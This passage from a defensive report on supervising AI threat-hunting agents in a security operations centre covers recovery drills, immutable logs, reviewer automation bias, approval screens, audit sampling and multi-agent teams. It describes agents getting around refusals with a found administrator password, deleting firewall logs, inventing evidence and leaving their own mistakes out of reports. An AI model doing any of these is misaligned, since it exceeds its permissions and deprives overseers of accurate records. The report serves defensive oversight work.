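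Still, an agent on a hunt has many of the same incentives to get around restrictions. In Dana's case, the agent needed the VPN log, which wasn't in the SIEM. Suppose it had found an administrator's password in a recorded command, logged in to the VPN and read the log there. It would have identified the attacker's server correctly, and a test that scored only the answer would have given it full marks. A SOC should also score how the agent got its answer, and accept "the data needed to settle this are missing" as a valid result. Otherwise it may select the agent that is best at getting around restrictions.

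The warning signs include a refused request followed by success through another route, a login to a system outside the hunt definition, and any use of an account other than the agent's own. The SOC can write detection rules for all three, as long as the agent can't edit the rules or suppress their alerts.

To reverse the damage, staff change any password the agent used, remove files it created and restore settings it changed. They can delete copies of data it shouldn't have read, but some of the data may already have reached an outside model provider. The data-protection officer then has to decide whether the company must notify anyone. If the affected system belongs to another organisation, somebody should both phone and email its security team.

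### Spreading one error everywhere at once

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that these were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that ran critical services. The failure didn't involve an AI agent. The update contained fixed patterns for detecting suspicious behaviour, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from the AI in its software. The case is a useful precedent because customers had trusted that software with deep access to their machines.

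CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how an update to the company's EDR software crashed customers' machines on 19 July 2024. In February, CrowdStrike had added a new type of detection pattern to the software. Its definition had 21 fields, but the code supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every pattern in the tests and the first updates accepted any value in field 21, so the software never had to read that value. One of the patterns released on 19 July required a specific value there. CrowdStrike's checking program, which was written to expect 21 values, approved the pattern. On customers' machines, the software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list and caused a crash.

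Part of CrowdStrike's software runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so when it crashed, the whole machine went down. The repair was simple but slow, because someone had to do it by hand on each machine unless the organisation could automate it. It involved starting the machine in safe mode and deleting the faulty file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* described. More than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

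CrowdStrike had not released the patterns in stages. It now sends each one to a small group first, watches for problems, and then extends it to larger groups or withdraws it. Customers can also choose when and where they receive these updates. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), security vendors in its partner programme must also release updates gradually, and must test their incident response. Microsoft has developed Quick Machine Recovery, which lets administrators repair PCs remotely even when the PCs can't start. It is also making it possible for security products to run outside the kernel, though CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* described this as optional for vendors.

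A SOC should also release changes to a hunting agent in stages, whether the change is a new model, new instructions, a permanent filter or a new playbook. But a small first group is less reliable for catching an agent's mistakes, because they tend to vary. A group of ten is enough to detect a file that crashes nearly every machine. If a new instruction makes the agent misjudge one laptop in 100, a group of 20 has only an 18% chance of including an affected laptop, assuming the errors are independent. With 200 laptops, the chance is 87%.

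Some agent errors don't show in a staged release. If a new filter hides intrusions, the first group looks quiet, and the SOC may take that as a reason to extend the filter to everyone. The team therefore needs to plant a few simulated attacks in each group and check that the agent finds them before extending the filter to the next. This takes longer than watching for crashes. In an emergency, the SOC may reasonably shorten the wait, but it should then require human approval for the agent's actions.

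Customers often can't control a staged release because the vendor runs the model. They should ask for notice of model changes and for the right to stay on the old version for a few weeks.

Rollback also applies to agents, but it requires an extra step. The machines hit by the CrowdStrike outage worked again once the faulty file was removed. Restoring an agent's previous instructions stops it from making new mistakes, but doesn't release the laptops it isolated or reopen the cases it closed. The SOC has to reverse those actions separately, which requires a complete list of them.

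The most important lesson is probably that recovery must not depend on the tool that failed. An agent that has misjudged a laptop may misjudge it again when asked to repair the damage. Staff also need a way to release laptops and restore accounts when the security console is unavailable. The instructions and emergency credentials for doing so need to be stored outside the systems the agent can affect.

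The technical fixes apply less well to agents. A program can count the fields in an update and reject it if the number is wrong, but no equally simple check can tell whether an agent has judged a login correctly. Moving software out of the kernel prevents many crashes, but an agent in the cloud that has permission to isolate a machine can still take it offline. Limiting the number of actions an agent can take addresses that risk more directly.

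### A recovery drill

United Nations University advises buyers of Perception to test rollback and recovery before relying on it. A company like Dana's could do this in a morning with spare laptops and accounts. The scenario is that the agent has mistaken a payroll software update for malware. It has isolated 12 laptops, disabled three accounts, withdrawn a cloud app's access to a mailbox and changed one firewall setting twice. It has also closed 140 alerts since the SOC last tested it. The person running the drill puts harmless simulated malware on one of the laptops, so a team that releases all 12 without checking fails.

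The team first stops the agent, including its scheduled hunts, queued actions and any other agents it has called. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI employee saw an alert about a model in training within three minutes. The system was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and it wasn't clear whether staff should stop it by hand. The run continued for two and a half hours (Origo, *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították*, 2026). An agent with a cap of 20 laptops an hour could isolate 50 in that time. Every analyst on shift should therefore have the authority and the command to stop the agent without asking a manager. Somebody also has to take over its alert queue.

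Stopping the agent may leave its logins valid, so the team next revokes its identity. If a separate program holds the write credentials, the team revokes those as well. It then sends a test request with each credential to confirm that it no longer works. The team should disable the identity rather than delete it, because analysts need its permanent identifier to search the logs. If the agent runs under Priya's account, disabling it also locks her out, and she may be the person best able to help.

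The team then lists everything the agent did, using records from the systems it acted on. The EDR log shows which laptops it isolated, the login system shows which accounts it disabled, and the mail system shows what it changed there. These logs need to be in storage that the agent can't write to. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from the Hugging Face breach, and its technical report calls for the controls that prevent, detect and mitigate attacks to be independent of one another. The agent's own report is still useful for comparison, because an action missing from it may point to a fault in the agent or to someone else using its account.

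When reversing the agent's actions, the team should first restore whatever the rest of the recovery depends on, and then whatever the most people need.

| Order | Action to undo | Check before undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disabled account of the helpdesk technician who repairs laptops | Recent logins look normal |
| 2 | Two changes to the firewall setting | The saved settings are still safe to use |
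| 3 | Isolation of 12 laptops, finance staff first | The suspicious file is the real payroll update |
| 4 | The other two disabled accounts | The owners confirm their recent logins by phone |
| 5 | The cloud app's access to the mailbox | The owner recognises the app |

The team has to undo the two firewall changes in reverse order. The copy saved before the second change already contains the first, so restoring the copies in the order the agent made them would leave the first change in place. The team should also release the laptops one at a time or in small groups, because the agent may have been right to isolate some of them. The laptop with simulated malware should stay isolated.

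The team should practice this step once with the EDR console switched off. If nobody can release a laptop without the console, the company has the same weakness that made the CrowdStrike repair slow.

Last, the team has to re-examine the cases the agent has closed since it last passed its tests, because the error may have begun well before anyone noticed it. Reviewing the 140 alerts at ten minutes each takes more than 23 hours, so analysts begin with administrator accounts and with cases whose logs will soon expire. A person or a different model should do the checking, since the same agent would probably repeat its reasoning. If a closed case turns out to be a real intrusion, analysts start a new hunt from the date of that alert.

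## Supervising the agent day to day

On most days nobody will need to stop the agent. It will close alerts, report findings and ask for approval, and some of its work will be wrong. People who review AI output often miss its mistakes, so a SOC has to plan the review as carefully as it plans the agent's access.

### Who does what

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to know before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Dana's company might answer these questions as follows.

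| Role | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of threat hunting, with a deputy | Answers for the agent's results and decides what it may do |
| Access approver | A manager outside the hunting team | Grants and withdraws permissions |
| Reviewers | Two analysts, changing weekly | Check findings, closed cases and approvals |
| Incident reviewer | An analyst who didn't write the agent's instructions | Finds out why the agent went wrong |
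| Emergency stop | The analyst on shift or on call | Stops the agent without asking anyone |

The hunting team can be the agent's sponsor in the login system, but one named person has to decide whether a strange result matters.

Reviewers need to be able to see at least the data the agent can see. Suppose the agent closes an alert about an employee's login with a note that she was travelling. A reviewer who can't open the login records can judge whether the note sounds reasonable, but not whether the login came from a hotel or a rented server. Microsoft requires reviewers of its triage agent to have at least all the agent's permissions, but if an agent also makes changes, read access is usually enough to check them.

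CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that the NCSC also wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" quickly. Microsoft's triage agent has a pause control, but someone with the right permission has to be available to use it. A company without a night shift can put an analyst on call or run the agent only in working hours. Running it only in working hours is cheaper, but leaves the company without automatic containment outside those hours, when it needs it most.

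### What the log must hold

If the SOC discovers two months later that the agent wrongly closed the alert about Dana, someone has to work out what information the agent had at the time.

| What to record | What it lets a reviewer establish |
|---|---|
| Time, agent identity, and the alert or hunt definition | Which job the agent was doing |
| Versions of the model, instructions, memory and tools | Whether today's agent would work the same way |
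| Every query, its source, the row count and any warning of partial results | Where the agent looked and what it lacked |
| A copy of the raw results it relied on | Whether the evidence existed |
| Verdict, stated uncertainty and cited records | What the agent concluded, and from what |
| Each action, its exact target, the credential used and the old setting | What changed and how to undo it |
| Who approved or rejected the action, when, and what their screen showed | What that person knew |

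Running the agent again can't replace these records, because it may act differently on identical instructions, as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote that paper with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agent's explanation can't replace the records either, because the same model wrote it.

Logging the raw results matters because a model can invent evidence. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an AI assistant they built while working in a university SOC. In one report, the assistant named a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The domain looked like any other finding, and the analyst caught it only by asking where it had come from. If the log holds the raw results, a simple program can check every domain and address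 in every report against the alert and those results.

The agent must not be able to edit the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. A hunting agent reads text written by intruders, who have even more reason to make such a request. The software around the agent should therefore write the log entries, and the storage should accept new entries but prevent changes to existing ones until the retention period ends.

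Such logs grow large and repetitive, as the agencies also warn. Reviewers need a short summary of each case with links to the full record. Ordinary software should build the summary from the logged fields, since the agent could leave out its own mistakes. The preview of Microsoft's Project Perception recorded agents' activity, recommendations, approvals and human interventions in sessions. United Nations University advised buyers to check that they could export these records.

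### How often people catch a wrong verdict

Some of the best evidence comes from a Microsoft trial described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). The trial randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 reported emails. One group saw the Phishing Triage Agent's verdicts and explanations, a control group worked without them, and a third group received the emails in the agent's order without knowing the order was the agent's. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible explanations.

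| Agent's verdict | Error rate of analysts who saw it | Error rate of control group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |
| Rightly "not malicious" | 14% | 35% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Rightly "malicious" | 12% | 18% |

Analysts who saw a false all-clear from the agent missed the attack almost three times as often as analysts who saw no verdict. The agent's "malicious" verdicts had little effect, and the differences in the last two rows could be due to chance.

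Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent has cleared, because they tend to agree with it, and that the agent might as well close these emails without review. But analysts in the control group, who did not see the agent's verdict, caught 83% of the attacks it had cleared, so the results also support keeping the review and hiding the verdict. However, the control group wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails. One solution is for the reviewer to decide first and see the agent's reasons afterwards, with a second analyst settling any disagreement.

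*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. But a false all-clear misled many of Bono's participants, who were experts doing a familiar kind of task.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. Rejecting an agent's verdict should therefore take no more clicks than accepting it.

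Analysts seem more sceptical on live tickets. Six experienced analysts used Banstola and colleagues' assistant on 108 tickets in 2026. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%. However, their changes mostly made alerts look less serious. They deleted 34 recommended actions and added none, and they removed the assistant's stated uncertainty from 26 reports.

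Many of these changes were probably right. Fifteen of the uncertain alerts that analysts closed as harmless involved a kind of network tunnel that students often set up. But no independent expert checked the verdicts, so it's unclear how many attacks the analysts dismissed. The log should keep any uncertainty the agent originally flagged, even if the analyst deletes it from the report.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. As the practitioners handed more work to language models, their main concern shifted from false alarms to attacks that people miss because they rely on the model too much.

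### Why a good explanation is not enough

Bono created a false all-clear by attaching the agent's explanation of a genuine Microsoft 365 email to a malicious email that imitated one. The explanation was fluent and didn't obviously contradict the malicious email, but the verdict was wrong.

An agent's explanation can be true in every detail and still miss an attack. An agent might correctly report that an employee's login passed the second-factor check and that her laptop shows no malware, even though an attacker has taken over her session. The reviewer has to ask which fact would distinguish an attack from ordinary work, and whether the agent checked it.

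Showing analysts evidence straight from the source can encourage them to use an agent. Analysts in the university SOC used the assistant on only three tickets in the first four weeks or so. Banstola and colleagues then made the software attach screenshots of the pages the assistant had consulted, which the model itself couldn't produce. Analysts used the assistant on 105 more tickets over the next two months or so. The researchers attribute the change mainly to the screenshots, though they had no control group.

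The reviewer also needs to check that each record concerns the right machine or account, because a genuine screenshot can still support a false conclusion. One alert linked to a known malware sample as background, and the assistant looked up the sample and reported it as if someone had found it on the computer. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine, but it would not have shown that the malware was on the computer.

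### Approval screens

Frequent approval requests wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviews 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting some people choose to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not its effect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis in which participants approved 40% to 67% of the requests where an agent overstepped its task, depending on the set-up.

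A long run of approvals is weak evidence that an action is safe to automate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

Better approval screens reduce the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four screens with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen to approve or reject 12 requests, half of them harmful. In the main example, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

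| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Adds exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Adds the user's original limits and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Arranging them around the effect may have helped further, but the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They knew little about the agent, and half the requests they saw were harmful. Harmful requests are rarer in a SOC, so reviewers there may pay less attention.

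If the agent asks to disable the payroll service account, a useful approval screen would name the account, list the jobs that depend on it and give the date of the next pay run. It would also show the original records beside the agent's reasons and list any missing sources. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the user can reverse the action.

The owner can test the reviewers by planting a few requests that they ought to reject, with execution switched off. If reviewers approve these in three seconds, the approval gate isn't protecting the company. Sending reviewers fewer requests will probably help more than reminding them to concentrate.

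### Auditing the cases the agent closed

A regular audit can estimate how many real attacks the agent closes as harmless. Suppose the agent closes 3,000 alerts a month and reviewers check 300 of them at random. If a fraction r of the closed alerts are real attacks, the chance that the sample contains none is about

(1 − r)^300

This equals 5% when r is about 1%, so if the reviewers find no misses, the SOC can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. But 1% of 3,000 is 30, so the agent could still be missing up to 30 attacks a month after a clean audit. If it missed 15 a month, the reviewers would find none of them in about one audit in five.

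The limit of 30 assumes that reviewers recognise every miss they see. If they overlook 17% of them, as Bono's control group did, the limit rises to 36. If they see the agent's verdict first and overlook 46%, it rises to about 55.

A miss rate above 1% is realistic for email. Bono designed his trial to imitate an agent with 80% recall and 80% precision, which he says is close to what Microsoft measured internally before the product's release. About 12% of the reported emails in his sample were malicious. At those rates, about 120 of every 1,000 reports would be malicious, and the agent would close about 880 reports, including 24 of the malicious ones. The miss rate would be 2.7%, or about eight misses in a sample of 300 closed alerts, though the released agent may well do better.

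Larger samples soon take a lot of reviewers' time. To be 95% confident that there are fewer than five misses among the 3,000 cases, reviewers would have to check about 1,350 and find no misses. At ten minutes a case, this takes 225 hours, compared with 50 hours for 300 cases.

The SOC can use the same 50 hours to check a larger share of the risky cases. Suppose 200 of the closed alerts involve administrator or finance accounts, missing data, or text that an outsider may have planted. Reviewers check all 200 and a random 100 of the other 2,800.

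| | 300 at random | 200 risky and 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| Risky cases checked | 10% | 100% |
| Other cases checked | 10% | 3.6% |
| Misses found on average, if 8 are risky and 2 are not | 1 | 8 |
| Misses a clean audit still allows | About 30 | About 80, none in the risky group |

Sampling more heavily where the SOC expects misses finds far more of them if the SOC has guessed correctly. But the SOC then learns less about ordinary cases, so it should always keep part of the sample random.

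To estimate the total number of misses, the SOC has to weight the ones found in the sample. Each ordinary case in the sample represents 28 ordinary cases, while each risky case represents only itself. If reviewers find three risky misses and one ordinary miss, the estimate is 3 + 28, or 31 misses. This estimate is very rough, because 28 of the 31 come from a single sampled case.

Reviewers know that the agent closed every case in the audit, so they can guess its verdict unless the owner hides it. The owner can do this by removing the agent's notes and mixing in about 20 confirmed past attacks. The SOC can also use the share of these attacks that reviewers recognise as its own figure in place of Bono's 17%. A program outside the agent's control should draw the sample.

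### Feedback and updates

Analysts who correct Microsoft's triage agent can preview the lesson it draws from their correction before they save it. They can give feedback only once per alert. If someone removes the agent, Microsoft deletes all the feedback, so a SOC should keep its own copy. Graewer warns that the agent has nothing to learn from if analysts ignore its verdicts instead of confirming or correcting them.

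Feedback can also make an agent worse. If the assistant in the university SOC had learned from the 26 reports in which analysts deleted its doubts, it might have begun to express fewer of them. The lesson "network tunnels are normal here" is reasonable for students' laptops but dangerous for a payroll server. A second analyst should therefore check that each lesson is narrow enough, then run the agent on some old cases with and without the lesson.

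Analysts may also want to rewrite the agent's instructions. When Banstola and colleagues allowed this, the median similarity between the agent's draft and the final report in the ticket was 98% under analysts' own instructions, compared with 70% under the original ones. This shows that analysts preferred the reports, but it doesn't show that the reports were more accurate. A SOC can let analysts change the layout freely but should review changes to what the agent searches or when it stops.

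A model update makes the old audit results much less useful, because 300 clean cases from the previous model are weak evidence about the new one. After rerunning its private tests, the SOC should restart the audit count and take a larger sample for the first month. It should also compare the share of alerts closed, the number of queries per hunt and the number of data gaps reported before and after the update. Someone should investigate any sudden change in these figures, although a change doesn't prove that the agent has become worse. Graewer recommends introducing one agent at a time with a 30-day baseline, which makes such changes easier to trace.

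### Teams of agents

Some security products divide the work among several agents, and a model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No software could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

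With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams of agents than for software built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. But when the agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A test of a single agent, or of a team on a different task, therefore can't show how a team of hunting agents will behave.

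Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice harm and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but the link was weaker for the recommender.

A group chat didn't reliably help. Nor did having agents review each other's work, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to fix any part of the software. Even this only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender.

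A triage agent in a SOC might note that Dana's login looks odd, leave the question to the investigation agent, and then close the case, so the investigation agent never receives it. To prevent this, the SOC could have one agent check the whole case and let it keep the case open. A short document would list what every case needs before it can be closed. The lead agent in the experiment could change any file, but a hunting team's lead agent shouldn't get every permission, because an attacker who hijacked it would get them too. The experiments used only Claude models and didn't involve security work, so the SOC should test this arrangement with a few planted attacks.

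These results also cast some doubt on a recommendation in the joint guidance from Australia and its partners. The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person approve them as well when the stakes are high. Agents may be better at approving one action than at reviewing software, because the task is simpler. Until a SOC has evidence of that, it shouldn't substitute a second agent's approval for a person's.

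### What governments advise

The joint guidance, published in May 2026, is the most detailed and the strictest of the official documents. The agencies, which include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which on a strict reading would rule out an agent that searches every employee's logins. They also call for human approval where an error could do serious harm, such as when resetting systems or deleting critical records, as Cybersecurity Dive reports.

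The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took a more favourable view of defensive agents in a statement on 24 July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It expects agents to become a powerful aid to defenders, but advises organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to expand autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards mature. The statement refers readers to the May guidance, so it doesn't replace that guidance. A narrowly defined, read-only hunt seems a reasonable place to start under both documents, if the company treats the records the agent reads as sensitive.

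The NCSC's newest advice, dated 20 August, is interim and formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC ties the amount of human involvement to the possible consequences, as DIGIT reports, and tells organisations not to rely on prompts alone. It also warns that an agent may lose an important restriction when it compresses its earlier context to save space, so the software may have to repeat critical instructions during a long hunt.

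Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) describes a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to AI, with versions for single agents and for teams of agents. This suits a company that already uses the catalogue for audits, but the company should check which versions NIST has since issued.

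The agencies broadly agree on narrow permissions, monitoring and human oversight. But the Australian Signals Directorate doesn't specify how much assurance justifies more autonomy, so each SOC has to set its own thresholds.

### When to widen, hold or withdraw autonomy

The owner can review these signs each month, separately for each action the agent may take.

| Evidence | Widen | Hold | Withdraw |
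|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of closed cases | Three months within the agreed limit | A miss whose cause the team has found and fixed | A serious miss, or a second one with the same cause |
| Planted approval requests | Reviewers reject nearly all | Too few to judge | Reviewers approve several |
| The agent's conduct | Stays within every hunt definition | A refused request that nobody has explained yet | Uses another account or weakens monitoring |
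| Logs | A reviewer can reconstruct any case chosen at random | Gaps in records of searches | An action without a log entry |
| Staff | Audits are on time and someone can always stop the agent | Audits are late | Nobody can stop it at some hours |

The SOC should widen the agent's autonomy only if it sees every sign in the first column. One sign in the last column is enough reason to withdraw autonomy. A month with few attacks provides little evidence either way, so the owner should leave the agent's autonomy unchanged.

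Withdrawal can be partial. If the agent wrongly disables two accounts, it can go back to asking before disabling accounts but continue to isolate laptops without asking. If it has used an account other than its own, the problem goes beyond one action, and the SOC should remove all its write access until the incident reviewer has finished. If results from the planted requests are poor, approval no longer provides much protection, so the agent should only recommend actions, and a person should carry them out after opening the records.

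The joint guidance also recommends restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. This is safer than waiting for the monthly review, but an intruder might trigger the restriction to disable the agent, so the restriction should also alert an analyst. Any analyst on shift should be able to reduce the agent's autonomy, but only the owner should be able to restore it.
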